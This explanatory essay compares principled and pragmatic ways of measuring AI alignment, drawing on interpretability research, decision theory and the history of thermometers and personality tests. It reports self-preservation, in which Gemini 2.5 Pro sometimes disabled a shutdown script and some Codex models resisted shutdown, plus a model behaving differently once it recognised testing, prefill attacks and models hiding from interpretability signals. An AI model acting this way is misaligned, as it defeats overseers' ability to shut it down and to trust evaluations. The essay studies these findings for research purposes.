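# Principled and Pragmatic Metrics for Measuring AI Alignment

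## What makes a metric principled or pragmatic, and when is it useful?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems use their abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Researchers want to know whether a system is honest, whether it is safe enough to release, and whether anyone understands what goes on inside it. They can't measure these properties directly, so they choose numbers to represent them, such as the share of test questions on which a model lies. The choice matters because companies and governments consider these numbers when deciding what to build, release or restrict.

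Researchers can justify a metric by deriving it from a definition or a theorem. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) calls for more of this, arguing that AI evaluation relies on ad hoc metrics whose results can't be properly compared, and that it lacks the formal foundation measurement has in other sciences. Researchers can also keep whichever metric turns out to predict something that matters. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies models' inner workings, moved toward this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), after concluding that its earlier work would have gone much faster if it had judged progress by practical tasks.

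### How developers train and test models

Most of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means running examples through the network and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its mistakes. Developers then test the network on held-out data, examples not used in training, to check whether it has learned a general pattern or only memorized what it saw. The generalization gap is the difference between the network's error on its training data and its error on new data.

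The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, describes how developers train large models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, takes the most computing power. Developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In later stages, which prepare the model for use, many developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalizes it for undesirable ones. People cannot score millions of outputs, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs as people would, and use its scores to train the first.

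An evaluation is any systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities or likely effects, before or after release. A benchmark is a standardized evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, which lets researchers compare models. If benchmark questions leak into the training data, a problem called data contamination, scores rise without any gain in ability.

### Constructs and the numbers that stand for them

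A construct is the property a researcher wants to measure, and a metric is the number that stands for it. The word "construct" comes from psychology, where *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) used it for an attribute that psychologists assume people have and expect test results to reflect. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the construct, task and metric of the AI benchmark GSM8K. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is a set of grade-school word problems. The metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key, so a model that had memorized the key would score very well.

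Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures what researchers claim it measures. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which borrows its account from educational testing, treats validity as a property of a particular use of the scores rather than of the test itself. One of the two main threats to validity it names is that a test can leave out part of the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators. The problem setters chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so good scores do not predict how a model handles large numbers.

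The other threat is that scores depend on something besides the construct. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found this in human ratings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The raw trend went flat when the stricter one joined, even though the agent's reliability, adjusted for the reviewers, rose by 0.53 standard deviations over about five months.

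Alignment tests have had a version of this problem. The DeepMind team reports that when Anthropic ran its existing tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to weaken that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The 0% rate was therefore a poor measure of alignment, even though it accurately counted what happened in the tests.

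Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from such findings that many benchmarks are largely useless. The count doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a benchmark may measure what its makers intended even if they offered no evidence that it does.

Predictive validity, a more modest property, is the degree to which a metric forecasts an outcome that wasn't used to build it. People can check it without interpreting the metric. Suppose, in Cronbach and Meehl's example, that a test score correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating. Questions about meaning arise only when someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety. AI tests often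 lack even predictive validity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

### Two ways to justify a metric

Researchers derive a principled metric from a definition or theorem, so its value has a stated meaning if the assumptions hold. For example, an opinion poll with about a thousand respondents has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, a figure that comes from the mathematics of random sampling rather than from past election results. If the people who answer pollsters differ from those who don't, the margin no longer covers the real error, even if the pollster calculates it correctly.

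The same mathematics applies to AI testing. Suppose testers run a model n times on independently drawn prompts and see no harmful output. If the true rate of harm were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So after 3,000 clean runs, the testers can state with 95% confidence that the model does harm in fewer than about one run in a thousand. To get to one in a million, they would need about three million clean runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends doing such calculations before the evaluation, so that a laboratory knows which claims a good result would support. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that prompts are drawn independently, but red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behavior on purpose, usually choose their prompts rather than draw them at random from real use.

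A pragmatic metric is one that researchers keep because they have found it predicts or improves something, whether or not a theory explains why. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who gives workers a test with blocks. The employer has no interest in blocks, but the score may predict something about the job. A reward model's score is a pragmatic metric in AI. Developers fit it to people's judgments rather than deriving it from a definition of a good answer, and they keep using it because training a model to raise the score tends to produce answers that people prefer, at least up to a point.

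Most metrics fall between these cases because researchers can use theory to define the target, to bound an error, or merely to suggest a formula. Doing one of these does not guarantee the others.

Perrier's treatment of capability mostly defines, in exact terms, what a capability scale would have to satisfy. It contains no test that anyone could run. Suppose that for every pair of AI systems, at least one is at least as capable as the other, and that if A ≥ B and B ≥ C, then A ≥ C. For any finite set of systems, a theorem then guarantees that researchers can assign each system a number that preserves the order. The numbers would only rank the systems; a gap of ten points would have no meaning without further axioms. The first condition fails when one system is better at coding and another at translation, unless someone decides how to weigh the two.

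By contrast, the bound from clean runs has a guaranteed limit on its error. But a human or a grading program has to decide which outputs count as harmful, because the mathematics does not define harm.

The score that disappointed the DeepMind team was less well justified than either of the previous two. The team was using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features, and hoped that people could understand what each feature meant. An obvious way to score such a network is to measure how much the rewriting loses at a given number of features. The team writes that perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but that it couldn't tell what a lower but non-zero error meant, or how low was low enough.

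A pragmatic metric can also become principled over time. People first trusted the thermometer because its readings matched their sense of hot and cold, as Cronbach and Meehl recount, and physicists only later worked out why mercury expands with heat.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a metric to stop tracking its construct once people or models optimize for it. The economist Charles Goodhart described statistical regularities that tend to collapse when people put pressure on them "for control purposes". *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training with human feedback, quotes that version beside the popular one, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (2022) distinguishes a true objective, which is hard to measure, from a proxy objective, which is easy to measure and usually rises and falls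 with it. Optimization searches for outputs with a high proxy score, and a harder search finds more outputs that score well on the proxy without doing well on the true objective. Reward models, which are imperfect proxies for human judgment, are a standard example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) starts from the common observation that pushing their scores too high can make the real results worse. Whether a metric with a theory behind it holds up better under optimization is an empirical question.

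### Decision-usefulness

A valid metric may still not be worth having. Decision-usefulness is how much the expected outcome of a choice improves when the decision-maker sees the metric first. It equals the lowest expected loss achievable without the metric, minus the average of the lowest expected losses achievable after each possible reading. The idea goes back to Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). It implies that if the best action is the same after every reading, the metric is worth nothing to that decision, however accurate it is. Kuwayama (2021), in *Value of Science 105*, gives the example of a highly accurate system for predicting asteroid impacts, which brings society little benefit if nobody can do anything about an asteroid. Zhang and Esposito prove an equivalent result for companies, that an evaluation is a pure expense when the firm cannot repair its AI agent in response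 to the findings.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the criterion. A developer believes there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model carries a loss of 100, and delaying a safe one carries a loss of 5. Releasing a safe model or delaying a dangerous one carries no loss.

With no metric, releasing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and delaying has an expected loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the developer delays. Releasing would be better only if the chance of danger fell below 5/105, or about 4.8%.

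A theoretical bound can be useless to the developer even if its proof is flawless. If a theorem guarantees that the chance of danger is no higher than some figure, but that figure is 60% for every model anyone actually builds, the developer still delays every time and the expected cost is still 4.5.

The next example is an ad hoc test, a collection of trick scenarios that somebody put together and kept because it had exposed bad models before. It catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones, but nobody can explain why these scenarios work and others don't. The developer releases the models that pass and delays the rest. Releasing dangerous models adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1.0, and delaying safe ones adds 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.9. The total is 1.9, so the test reduces the expected loss by 2.6. Even perfect knowledge would reduce it by only 4.5.

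Developers then train later models until they pass the scenarios, and some dangerous models learn to pass as well. In the table, the share of safe models that the test clears is fixed at 80%, while the catch rate falls.

| Dangerous models caught | Cost of obeying the test | Cost of the best decision | Decision-usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 75% | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 64% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
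| 50% | 5.9 | 4.5 | 0 |

When the catch rate falls to 64%, the test no longer reduces the expected loss. Below that, a developer who knows the catch rate delays whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. Its value to such a developer cannot be negative, because they can always ignore it. The lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, state this as a general rule. But if a developer still believes the catch rate is 90% when it is really 50%, following the test leads to an expected loss of 5.9, which is 1.4 more than with no test.

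Rigor and usefulness are separate properties. A metric's rigor concerns what its value means and under which assumptions. Its usefulness depends on whether a reading changes what somebody does, and on how much is at stake when it does. A rigorous metric can also be useful. Suppose mathematicians improved the theorem behind the 60% bound until it certified 58% of the safe models and never certified a dangerous one. The expected loss would then be 0.9 × 0.42 × 5, or 1.89, slightly lower than that of the ad hoc test at its best.

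Medicine's standard way of checking for the difference is decision curve analysis, which scores a diagnostic test by the net benefit of acting on it and compares that with defaults such as treating everyone or no one (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*). *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026) finds that researchers seldom run this analysis on machine-learning models that predict risk in heart surgery. In a large comparison where they did, the models had a modest advantage over the established risk score. For most of the published models, there is no evidence that using them would improve decisions.

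A metric's usefulness also depends on the decision it informs. Suppose the ad hoc test still performs at its full 90%, and the only change is that the developer starts out believing that 1% of such models are dangerous. Releasing now has an expected loss of 1.0, while following the test has an expected loss of 1.09. Even a model that the test flags has only a 4.3% chance of being dangerous, below the 4.8% above which delaying is better. The developer therefore releases every model regardless of the result, and the test, which reduced the expected loss by 2.6 in the earlier case, is worth nothing. This is a good reason to follow the advice in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) and specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before building it.

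## What are the arguments for each approach?

The trick-scenario test in the developer example became worthless once developers trained models to pass it. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks some metrics can stay useful even under that kind of training. His essay *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) defends attempts to define concepts such as "goal" and "agent" mathematically, and most of its argument applies to metrics in general.

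### Definitions that hold under pressure

Wentworth starts from a plan he considers obvious and bad, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to bring about the good ones. People will sometimes label a bad outcome as good, so the AI learns to produce outcomes that look good. Even with perfect labels, it may learn a target that matches them in training but not elsewhere. Neither problem looks serious until the system optimizes hard. In an old story about a Soviet nail factory, planners rewarded the number of nails and got tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got something closer to lumps of steel.

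Wentworth disputes the common conclusion that every metric is an imperfect proxy and will eventually fail like this. His counterexample comes from electronic security. Engineers worry that a device leaks its internal signals by radio, so they ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal ones. An adversary still extracts information by using fourth-order statistics (averages of products of four signal values), which correlation doesn't measure. If the engineers had ensured zero mutual information instead, no adversary could have learned anything from the radio signal.

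A small invented case shows the difference. Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1, equally often, and the device emits radio power Y = X². The correlation between X and Y is zero because the cases X = 1 and X = −1 cancel out. But the squares of the two signals match exactly, and radio silence gives away every zero. Mutual information picks this up:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

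The mutual information between X and Y is zero only when the two signals are statistically independent. Here it is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits that X carries. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no computation on Y can increase its information about X. So if the mutual information is zero, it stays zero under every strategy the adversary might try, including those nobody has thought of yet.

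Wentworth calls such a formulation the "True Name" of a concept. He counts a formulation as a True Name if both proof and experiment show that systems satisfying it have the properties people expect of the concept. He would like True Names for human values, or for a substitute such as corrigibility (roughly, an AI's openness to correction), and for underlying ideas such as optimization.

Commenters on *Why Agent Foundations?* criticized the radio example. One objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. Two fair coins, flipped three times each, may both come up heads, heads, tails. The mutual information estimated from that sample is 0.92 bits, the same as for the real leak above, although the coins are independent.

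Wentworth replied that an approximation is fine if it is good everywhere. Suppose a proxy never differs from the true value by more than ε. Choosing the option with the highest proxy score then loses at most 2ε of true value, because the proxy can overrate the chosen option and underrate the best one by at most ε each. Goodhart's law does serious damage only if the proxy is badly wrong somewhere and optimization reaches that region. The nail count was a decent proxy until the factory started making nails unlike any it had made before. This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone still has to establish that the error is small everywhere, and samples cover only the cases people have checked.

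Another commenter pointed out that two signals can leak a secret together even if neither does alone. For example, the device might leak a random bit by radio while its electricity use reveals whether that bit equals a bit of the secret key. An adversary with both signals can work out that bit of the key. Mutual information is still the right concept, but the engineers applied it to one channel when the adversary had two. A True Name can protect engineers against unexpected uses of the outputs they know about, but not against outputs they have overlooked.

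The argument therefore works only if the concept has an exact formulation and someone establishes that a real system satisfies it. Information has such a formulation, but human values may not, because people's preferences contradict one another and give poor guidance in unfamiliar situations. Wentworth replies that concepts tend to look messy until someone finds the right formulation, citing examples such as force, temperature and probability, which were once vague intuitions. These examples are all successes, though, so they are little evidence of how often such searches fail.

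He also admits that people can succeed without a True Name. Markets produced good nails long before economists could describe markets mathematically, and the one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher, looked secure long before anyone proved it. But he worries because people also repeatedly got both markets and encryption badly wrong, not knowing which parts mattered. If ad hoc metrics kept tracking their targets under heavy optimization, there would be much less need for True Names. A system that met a well-supported definition and still misbehaved would be stronger evidence against his view.

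### Experiments that measure something else

Wentworth's *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022) bases a different objection on his work as a data scientist at a startup. He ran experiments on its sign-up pages and concluded that users cared about things like the content of particular screens. He later found from server logs that slow loading during traffic spikes mattered far more than anything he had tested. Reordering two screens had helped because it put an extra screen before the slow one, which hid the delay. The spikes also affected many users at once, but his statistics treated users as independent, so he had mistaken noise for real effects.

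Wentworth draws a "First Law of Experiment Design" from this: "you are not measuring what you think you are measuring." Anthropic's 0% misalignment rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits it well. But the law isn't much of an argument for deriving metrics from definitions, because Wentworth's remedy is to measure more things. He retells Richard Feynman's story of an experimenter who wanted rats to pick the third door from wherever they started. The rats kept returning to the door where the food had been. The experimenter repainted the doors, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor, but they still found it. Finally he worked out that they recognized the place by the sound of the floor, and he laid the corridor in sand. He ruled out one cue after another, without a theory of how rats navigate.

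A pragmatist could add that the startup didn't need to know why a change worked. If one order of screens reliably brought in more sign-ups, that was the order to use. The wrong explanation would have hurt the company only if conditions changed, for instance if it fixed its servers and kept the extra screen.

### Systems stronger than any tested so far

Alignment researchers can test only the systems that exist, but much of their concern is about more capable ones. Many have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, expects AGI to look very different from current models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), he gives this as a main reason for trying to understand neural networks completely. He compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to broken software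 that somebody fixed by switching settings until it ran again. Researchers who know why a method works have a better idea of which changes would break it.

The bound from clean test runs has the same limitation, since it covers only the model and the source of prompts that testers used. To draw conclusions about the next model, testers must assume something about what the two models have in common. Even "the trend will continue" is such an assumption, and the test runs can't justify it.

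Theories also have to extrapolate, because researchers have checked the assumptions behind them only on existing systems. A definition of "goal" that suits today's networks may not suit a different design. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team argues that anyone who expects AGI to be wildly different should be less excited about nearly all empirical safety work, and that much existing interpretability work transfers poorly. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be roughly similar to current language models, but concedes that more foundational research looks better if they aren't.

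The disagreement is mostly about how much will change, and researchers can test some of that in advance. One commenter on the DeepMind post discusses prefill attacks, in which a tester forces a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and lets it continue. These attacks are good at extracting secrets from current models, but the commenter expects smarter models to recognize them, and proposes making a current model aware of the attack to see whether it still works. Gao's argument would be weaker if methods validated on one generation of models kept working for several more, or if methods with a good theory behind them failed just as often as the rest.

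### North Stars and proxy tasks

The DeepMind team starts with a "North Star", a goal that would be a meaningful step toward AGI going well but that researchers usually can't test on today's models. They then choose a proxy task that they can test, and ask whether success on it would convince them they had made progress toward the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need a different task.

For example, the North Star might be to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. As a proxy task, researchers train a model to have a particular hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. Success can be judged objectively because the researchers who trained the model know the answer. The team likes this exercise but points out that in one published version, the investigators had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents was obviously suspicious. Some of their solutions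 were therefore essentially sophisticated searches of the dataset, which might not work on a goal that a model had picked up by accident.

Success at a task should change researchers' minds more when the task is hard for methods that don't work. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a new method is real progress, and that a method that is real progress would succeed at the task 80% of the time. If a useless method would succeed 10% of the time, success raises their confidence from 20% to 67%, but if a useless method would succeed 60% of the time, success raises it only to 25%.

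In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, says that an objective task helps researchers find out whether an insight is true, while the North Star helps them judge whether it is useful. He still wants researchers to follow their curiosity, but to check in after a set period, ideally two weeks, and look for a task that confirms what they found. The task can be as simple as testing a prediction. For example, if a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests.

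The team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, which it calls "method minimalism". These include changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, and steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through math problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they did not go on to more complex methods.

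The DeepMind team reports that when the research group Palisade later gave the same clarification to some Codex models, which specialize in programming, a few still occasionally resisted. The simple explanation that held for Gemini did not fully carry over to these models. Gao would expect this of a finding that doesn't identify a mechanism, although a complete account of Gemini's weights might not have carried over to Codex either.

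More controversially, the team wants researchers to judge ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks by the same standard, how much they help with tasks. It came to this view after working with sparse autoencoders. The team assumes that long-term progress breaks down into shorter steps that researchers can check along the way, and believes this would hold even if AGI were 20 years off. A line of work that failed every available task for years and then proved essential would be evidence against this assumption.

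The DeepMind team itself describes a milder counterexample, from Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is, and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers had nothing to test until they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to the character. The DeepMind team grants that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started from proxy tasks. It credits the success to unusually good judgment and early access to new models, and doesn't expect most researchers to have either.

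### Can ambitious research measure its own progress?

Gao agrees that a field needs feedback, but thinks ambitious interpretability can get it without practical tasks. One way is to write an explanation of when a feature activates, replace its real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and see whether the model performs worse. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of this general kind, so researchers use weaker tests and try to progress to stronger ones.

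Gao thinks his team is making progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen 64-channel attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. His team can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing model.

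If every method currently scores zero on a test, the test can't help researchers choose between them. The weaker tests can rank methods, but researchers then need a reason to care about the ranking, which was the DeepMind team's problem with reconstruction scores. Gao's reason is the large potential benefit of full understanding, which he compares to a debugger, a tool that lets programmers look inside a running program and discover all at once how many of their assumptions were wrong.

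A commenter on Gao's post doubts that anyone can answer questions about a model with certainty, because that would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might invalidate the answer, and no person can keep that much detail in mind. The commenter also asks why the project should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic if good but fallible arguments are enough. Gao's case can still hold if partial understanding becomes more reliable as the scores improve, but it would be much weaker if circuits with better scores were no better at predicting what a model does in new situations.

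### Discoveries whose use nobody foresaw

In a comment on the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to its whole style of reasoning. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. Rohin Shah, whom the DeepMind team credits with reaching many of its conclusions first, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work.

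David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, makes a similar case with a story about glass (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were selling spectacles, a practical product. In 1609 Galileo ground lenses from Murano glass for a telescope and showed Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

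A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been thinking about whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and edited the piece. With that correction, Galileo's story is a better example of research guided by theory than by curiosity, because Copernicus's theory had given him a reason to care about what he saw.

Within AI, Potts (2025) notes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns) led to better state space models, a different type of network. All of these examples are successes, but the argument depends on how often undirected work succeeds and how much it yields when it does. Neither Ngo nor Bau counts the projects that failed.

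The DeepMind team concedes more here than anywhere else. It writes that basic science may well produce the largest breakthroughs, that its own members disagree about how much priority to give it, and that some fraction of the field should pursue it. It argues only that the next researcher to choose a project should lean toward pragmatism, because so many others already find curiosity-driven work more appealing. That argument is compatible with most of what Ngo and Bau say. But it depends on what the field is doing at the time, and the team admits it has trouble telling how crowded ambitious reverse-engineering is.

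### Goodhart's law and proxy tasks

The DeepMind team also concedes that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception completely. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the real goal and to test on different data.

Critics in 2026 thought this was too little. One asked how researchers would know that a proxy had stopped tracking the North Star before they had spent months on it. They chose the proxy because they couldn't test the North Star, so they can't compare the two directly. Another critic noted that work on a model's internals takes more resources than prompting, and worried that if both were judged by the same practical score, researchers would drop internals work that taught them something but didn't improve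 the score. The whole field would then be optimizing the proxy, even if every researcher were careful.

How much this matters depends on how hard people optimize for the metric. Testing a single prediction once at the end of a project involves very little optimization, while a leaderboard on which hundreds of teams compete for years involves a great deal. So does training a model against an interpretability signal, which a commenter on Gao's post warns rewards the model for hiding what the signal detects. Researchers can get some warning by keeping a second task in reserve. If scores on the main task keep rising while scores on the reserve task stall, the main task has probably become a worse proxy. If both keep rising, the critics have less to worry about, although results from both tasks on current models could still be misleading about future models in the same way.

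### Predictions

These arguments lead to different expectations about what happened when researchers actually had to choose a metric.

If Wentworth is right about True Names, metrics with a sound definition should keep tracking their targets under optimization for longer than ad hoc metrics that were equally accurate at the start. The comparison has to control for starting accuracy because a metric can also track its target for longer simply by being more accurate to begin with.

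If Gao is right about extrapolation, theory should help most on systems unlike the ones researchers have already studied. A formula fitted to past data might predict familiar systems much better than the theory does, but new ones worse. If the formula predicts both better, the theory has not improved the forecast.

If the DeepMind team is right, scores based on a method's own workings will often be poor predictors of what it can do. We would also expect researchers who added practical tasks to have abandoned weak methods sooner, without discarding any that later proved important.

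If Ngo and Bau are right, there should be theories that failed the practical tests of their day but later became indispensable for uses their inventors could not have foreseen.

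## What happened when older sciences chose between theory and data?

Wentworth lists temperature among the vague intuitions that turned out to have an exact formulation. But physicists had to choose between thermometers long before they had that formulation. The philosopher Hasok Chang wrote a book explaining how they did it. NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature* summarize the book and include tables of the original measurements.

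### Thermometers before a theory of heat

A thermometer shows the height of a liquid, and converting that height into temperature requires a rule. To test the rule, scientists would need to know the true temperatures, and for that they would need a thermometer they already trusted. Chang calls this circle the problem of nomic measurement, because the missing rule is a law connecting the two quantities.

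Suppose instrument makers mark each thermometer 0 at the melting point of ice and 100 at the boiling point of water, then divide the space between into equal steps. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. All three agree at 0 and 100, so checking them there doesn't show which is right in between.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to determine by calculation which liquid made the most accurate thermometer. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of water at the melting and boiling points should give a temperature halfway between them, which was 40 on his scale, where water boiled at 80. Mercury read 38.6, the closest of the seven liquids he compared, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, and nobody could check that without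 a thermometer they already trusted.

More theory didn't help. The leading theories of the time treated heat as a material fluid called caloric. John Dalton used one version to argue that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy used another to argue that they were cooler. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric theory to argue for air thermometers. For a gas of density ρ with an amount c of free caloric in each molecule, he argued that the pressure is P = K₁ρ²c² and the temperature is T = K₂ρc². Dividing the first by the second gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas is proportional to its temperature.

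The algebra is correct, and the conclusion is close to what physicists believe today. But Laplace's principled metric rested on false assumptions about caloric, which doesn't exist, and checking the derivation would not have revealed the error.

Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, asked for much less. If one type of thermometer shows true temperatures, thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Chang calls this requirement comparability. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the glass. When the air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0. Regnault filled two air thermometers with air at different densities, and they stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees.

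This test assumes only that a place can't have two temperatures at once, yet it settled a choice that caloric theorists had argued over for decades. But it can only rule thermometers out, so several types might have passed and still disagreed with one another, or every type might have failed. The NYU notes also point out that Regnault never showed that air expands evenly as it warms.

Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. People start with knowledge they have reason to doubt, use it to build something better, and then use the result to correct what they started with. In one example from the NYU notes, Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of fluids. The mixing vessel's own temperature shifted the result, so he needed a vessel already at the temperature he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting with a guess, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to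 the measured temperature, and repeating.

Suppose the right answer is 40 degrees, and warming the vessel takes a quarter as much heat as warming the fluids. If the vessel starts at 50, the mixture settles at (40 + 0.25 × 50)/1.25 = 42. Starting the vessel at 42 gives 40.4, and starting it at 40.4 gives 40.08. Each round cuts the error to a fifth of its previous size, even though nobody knows the right answer. Some iterative methods are less reliable. The notes compare the process to Newton's method for solving equations, which can fail to converge after a bad first guess.

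Theory became useful again once Lord Kelvin defined absolute temperature without reference to any particular substance. No real gas fits the definition exactly, so physicists used readings from gas thermometers to estimate how far real gases depart from it, and corrected the thermometers accordingly.

Temperature got an exact formulation, as Wentworth says, but people first needed decent instruments, which they chose mostly for consistency. AI researchers may find the same route harder. Anyone can melt ice and get the same fixed point, but there is no known equivalent for honesty. An AI system may also change its behavior because it is being measured, which mercury does not do.

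### Personality tests

Psychologists had the same argument more openly, and eventually they compared the two approaches. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), from the early 1940s, is a long list of true-or-false statements. According to *Objective Personality Testing*, a textbook chapter, the test's makers gave a very large pool of statements to patients with a particular diagnosis and to a control group. They kept the statements that the two groups answered differently, regardless of what the statements were about.

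Paul Meehl defended this approach in 1945. He argued that testers don't have to believe what people say about themselves, but should treat each answer as a piece of behavior and find out by experiment what else goes with it. This also makes the test harder to fake, because people can't easily guess which answer counts against them.

But the method depends heavily on which groups psychologists compare. The MMPI's controls were mostly white Midwesterners with about eight years of schooling, who were waiting at a hospital and agreed to spend four or five hours on a questionnaire. The method can also select statements that separate the groups only by chance. If psychologists try 1,000 useless statements and keep those that separate the groups at the usual 5% significance level, they will keep about 50. Tests built this way therefore tend to predict less well on new people than on the original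 groups.

Jane Loevinger made the case for theory in 1957. Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, quotes her complaint that this kind of testing adds no more to psychology than rules for boiling an egg add to chemistry. She thought psychologists face few decisions where such rules are enough, and many more where a deeper theory would help. Revelle replies that boiling an egg is sometimes more important in practice than years of studying chemistry. But Revelle and Garner, in an earlier chapter called *Measurement*, grant that every new outcome needed its own validation study and that the studies didn't seem to add up to general knowledge, which was part of her point.

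In 1971, Douglas Jackson went further and argued that psychologists should define a trait first, then write statements to fit the definition. He doubted that statements with no visible connection to the trait would keep working in new samples.

Hase and Goldberg had already tested the rival methods in 1967. They built six sets of 11 scales from the statements in an existing questionnaire, the California Psychological Inventory. For one set, they picked statements that separated known groups. For another, they used factor analysis, which finds statements that people tend to answer alike. Two more relied on judgment, one guided by a formal theory and one by common sense. The last two were controls, one based on people's answering habits and one made of randomly chosen statements. They checked how well each set predicted 13 outcomes, such as peer ratings and grades, for about 200 women at university.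 The first four sets did about equally well, and all of them beat the controls.

Later comparisons mostly agreed. *Construction strategies for multiscale personality inventories* (Burisch, 1978) repeated a follow-up study by Goldberg with 138 students, using peer ratings on 21 traits as the outcomes. The choice of method explained very little of the variation in validity, but the theory-based scales were much shorter and took much less work. Burisch's 1984 review of the literature also found that no method was consistently better at prediction, so he recommended the theory-based one because it took less work and gave results that were easier to interpret.

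There was at least one exception. *Comparative validity of a prototype scale construction strategy* (Broughton, 1981) compared six methods on 234 fraternity members and 21 outcomes. A new "prototype" method, designed to improve on the theory-based one, did better than the other five. Some ways of using theory may therefore be better than others, even if theory in general has no advantage.

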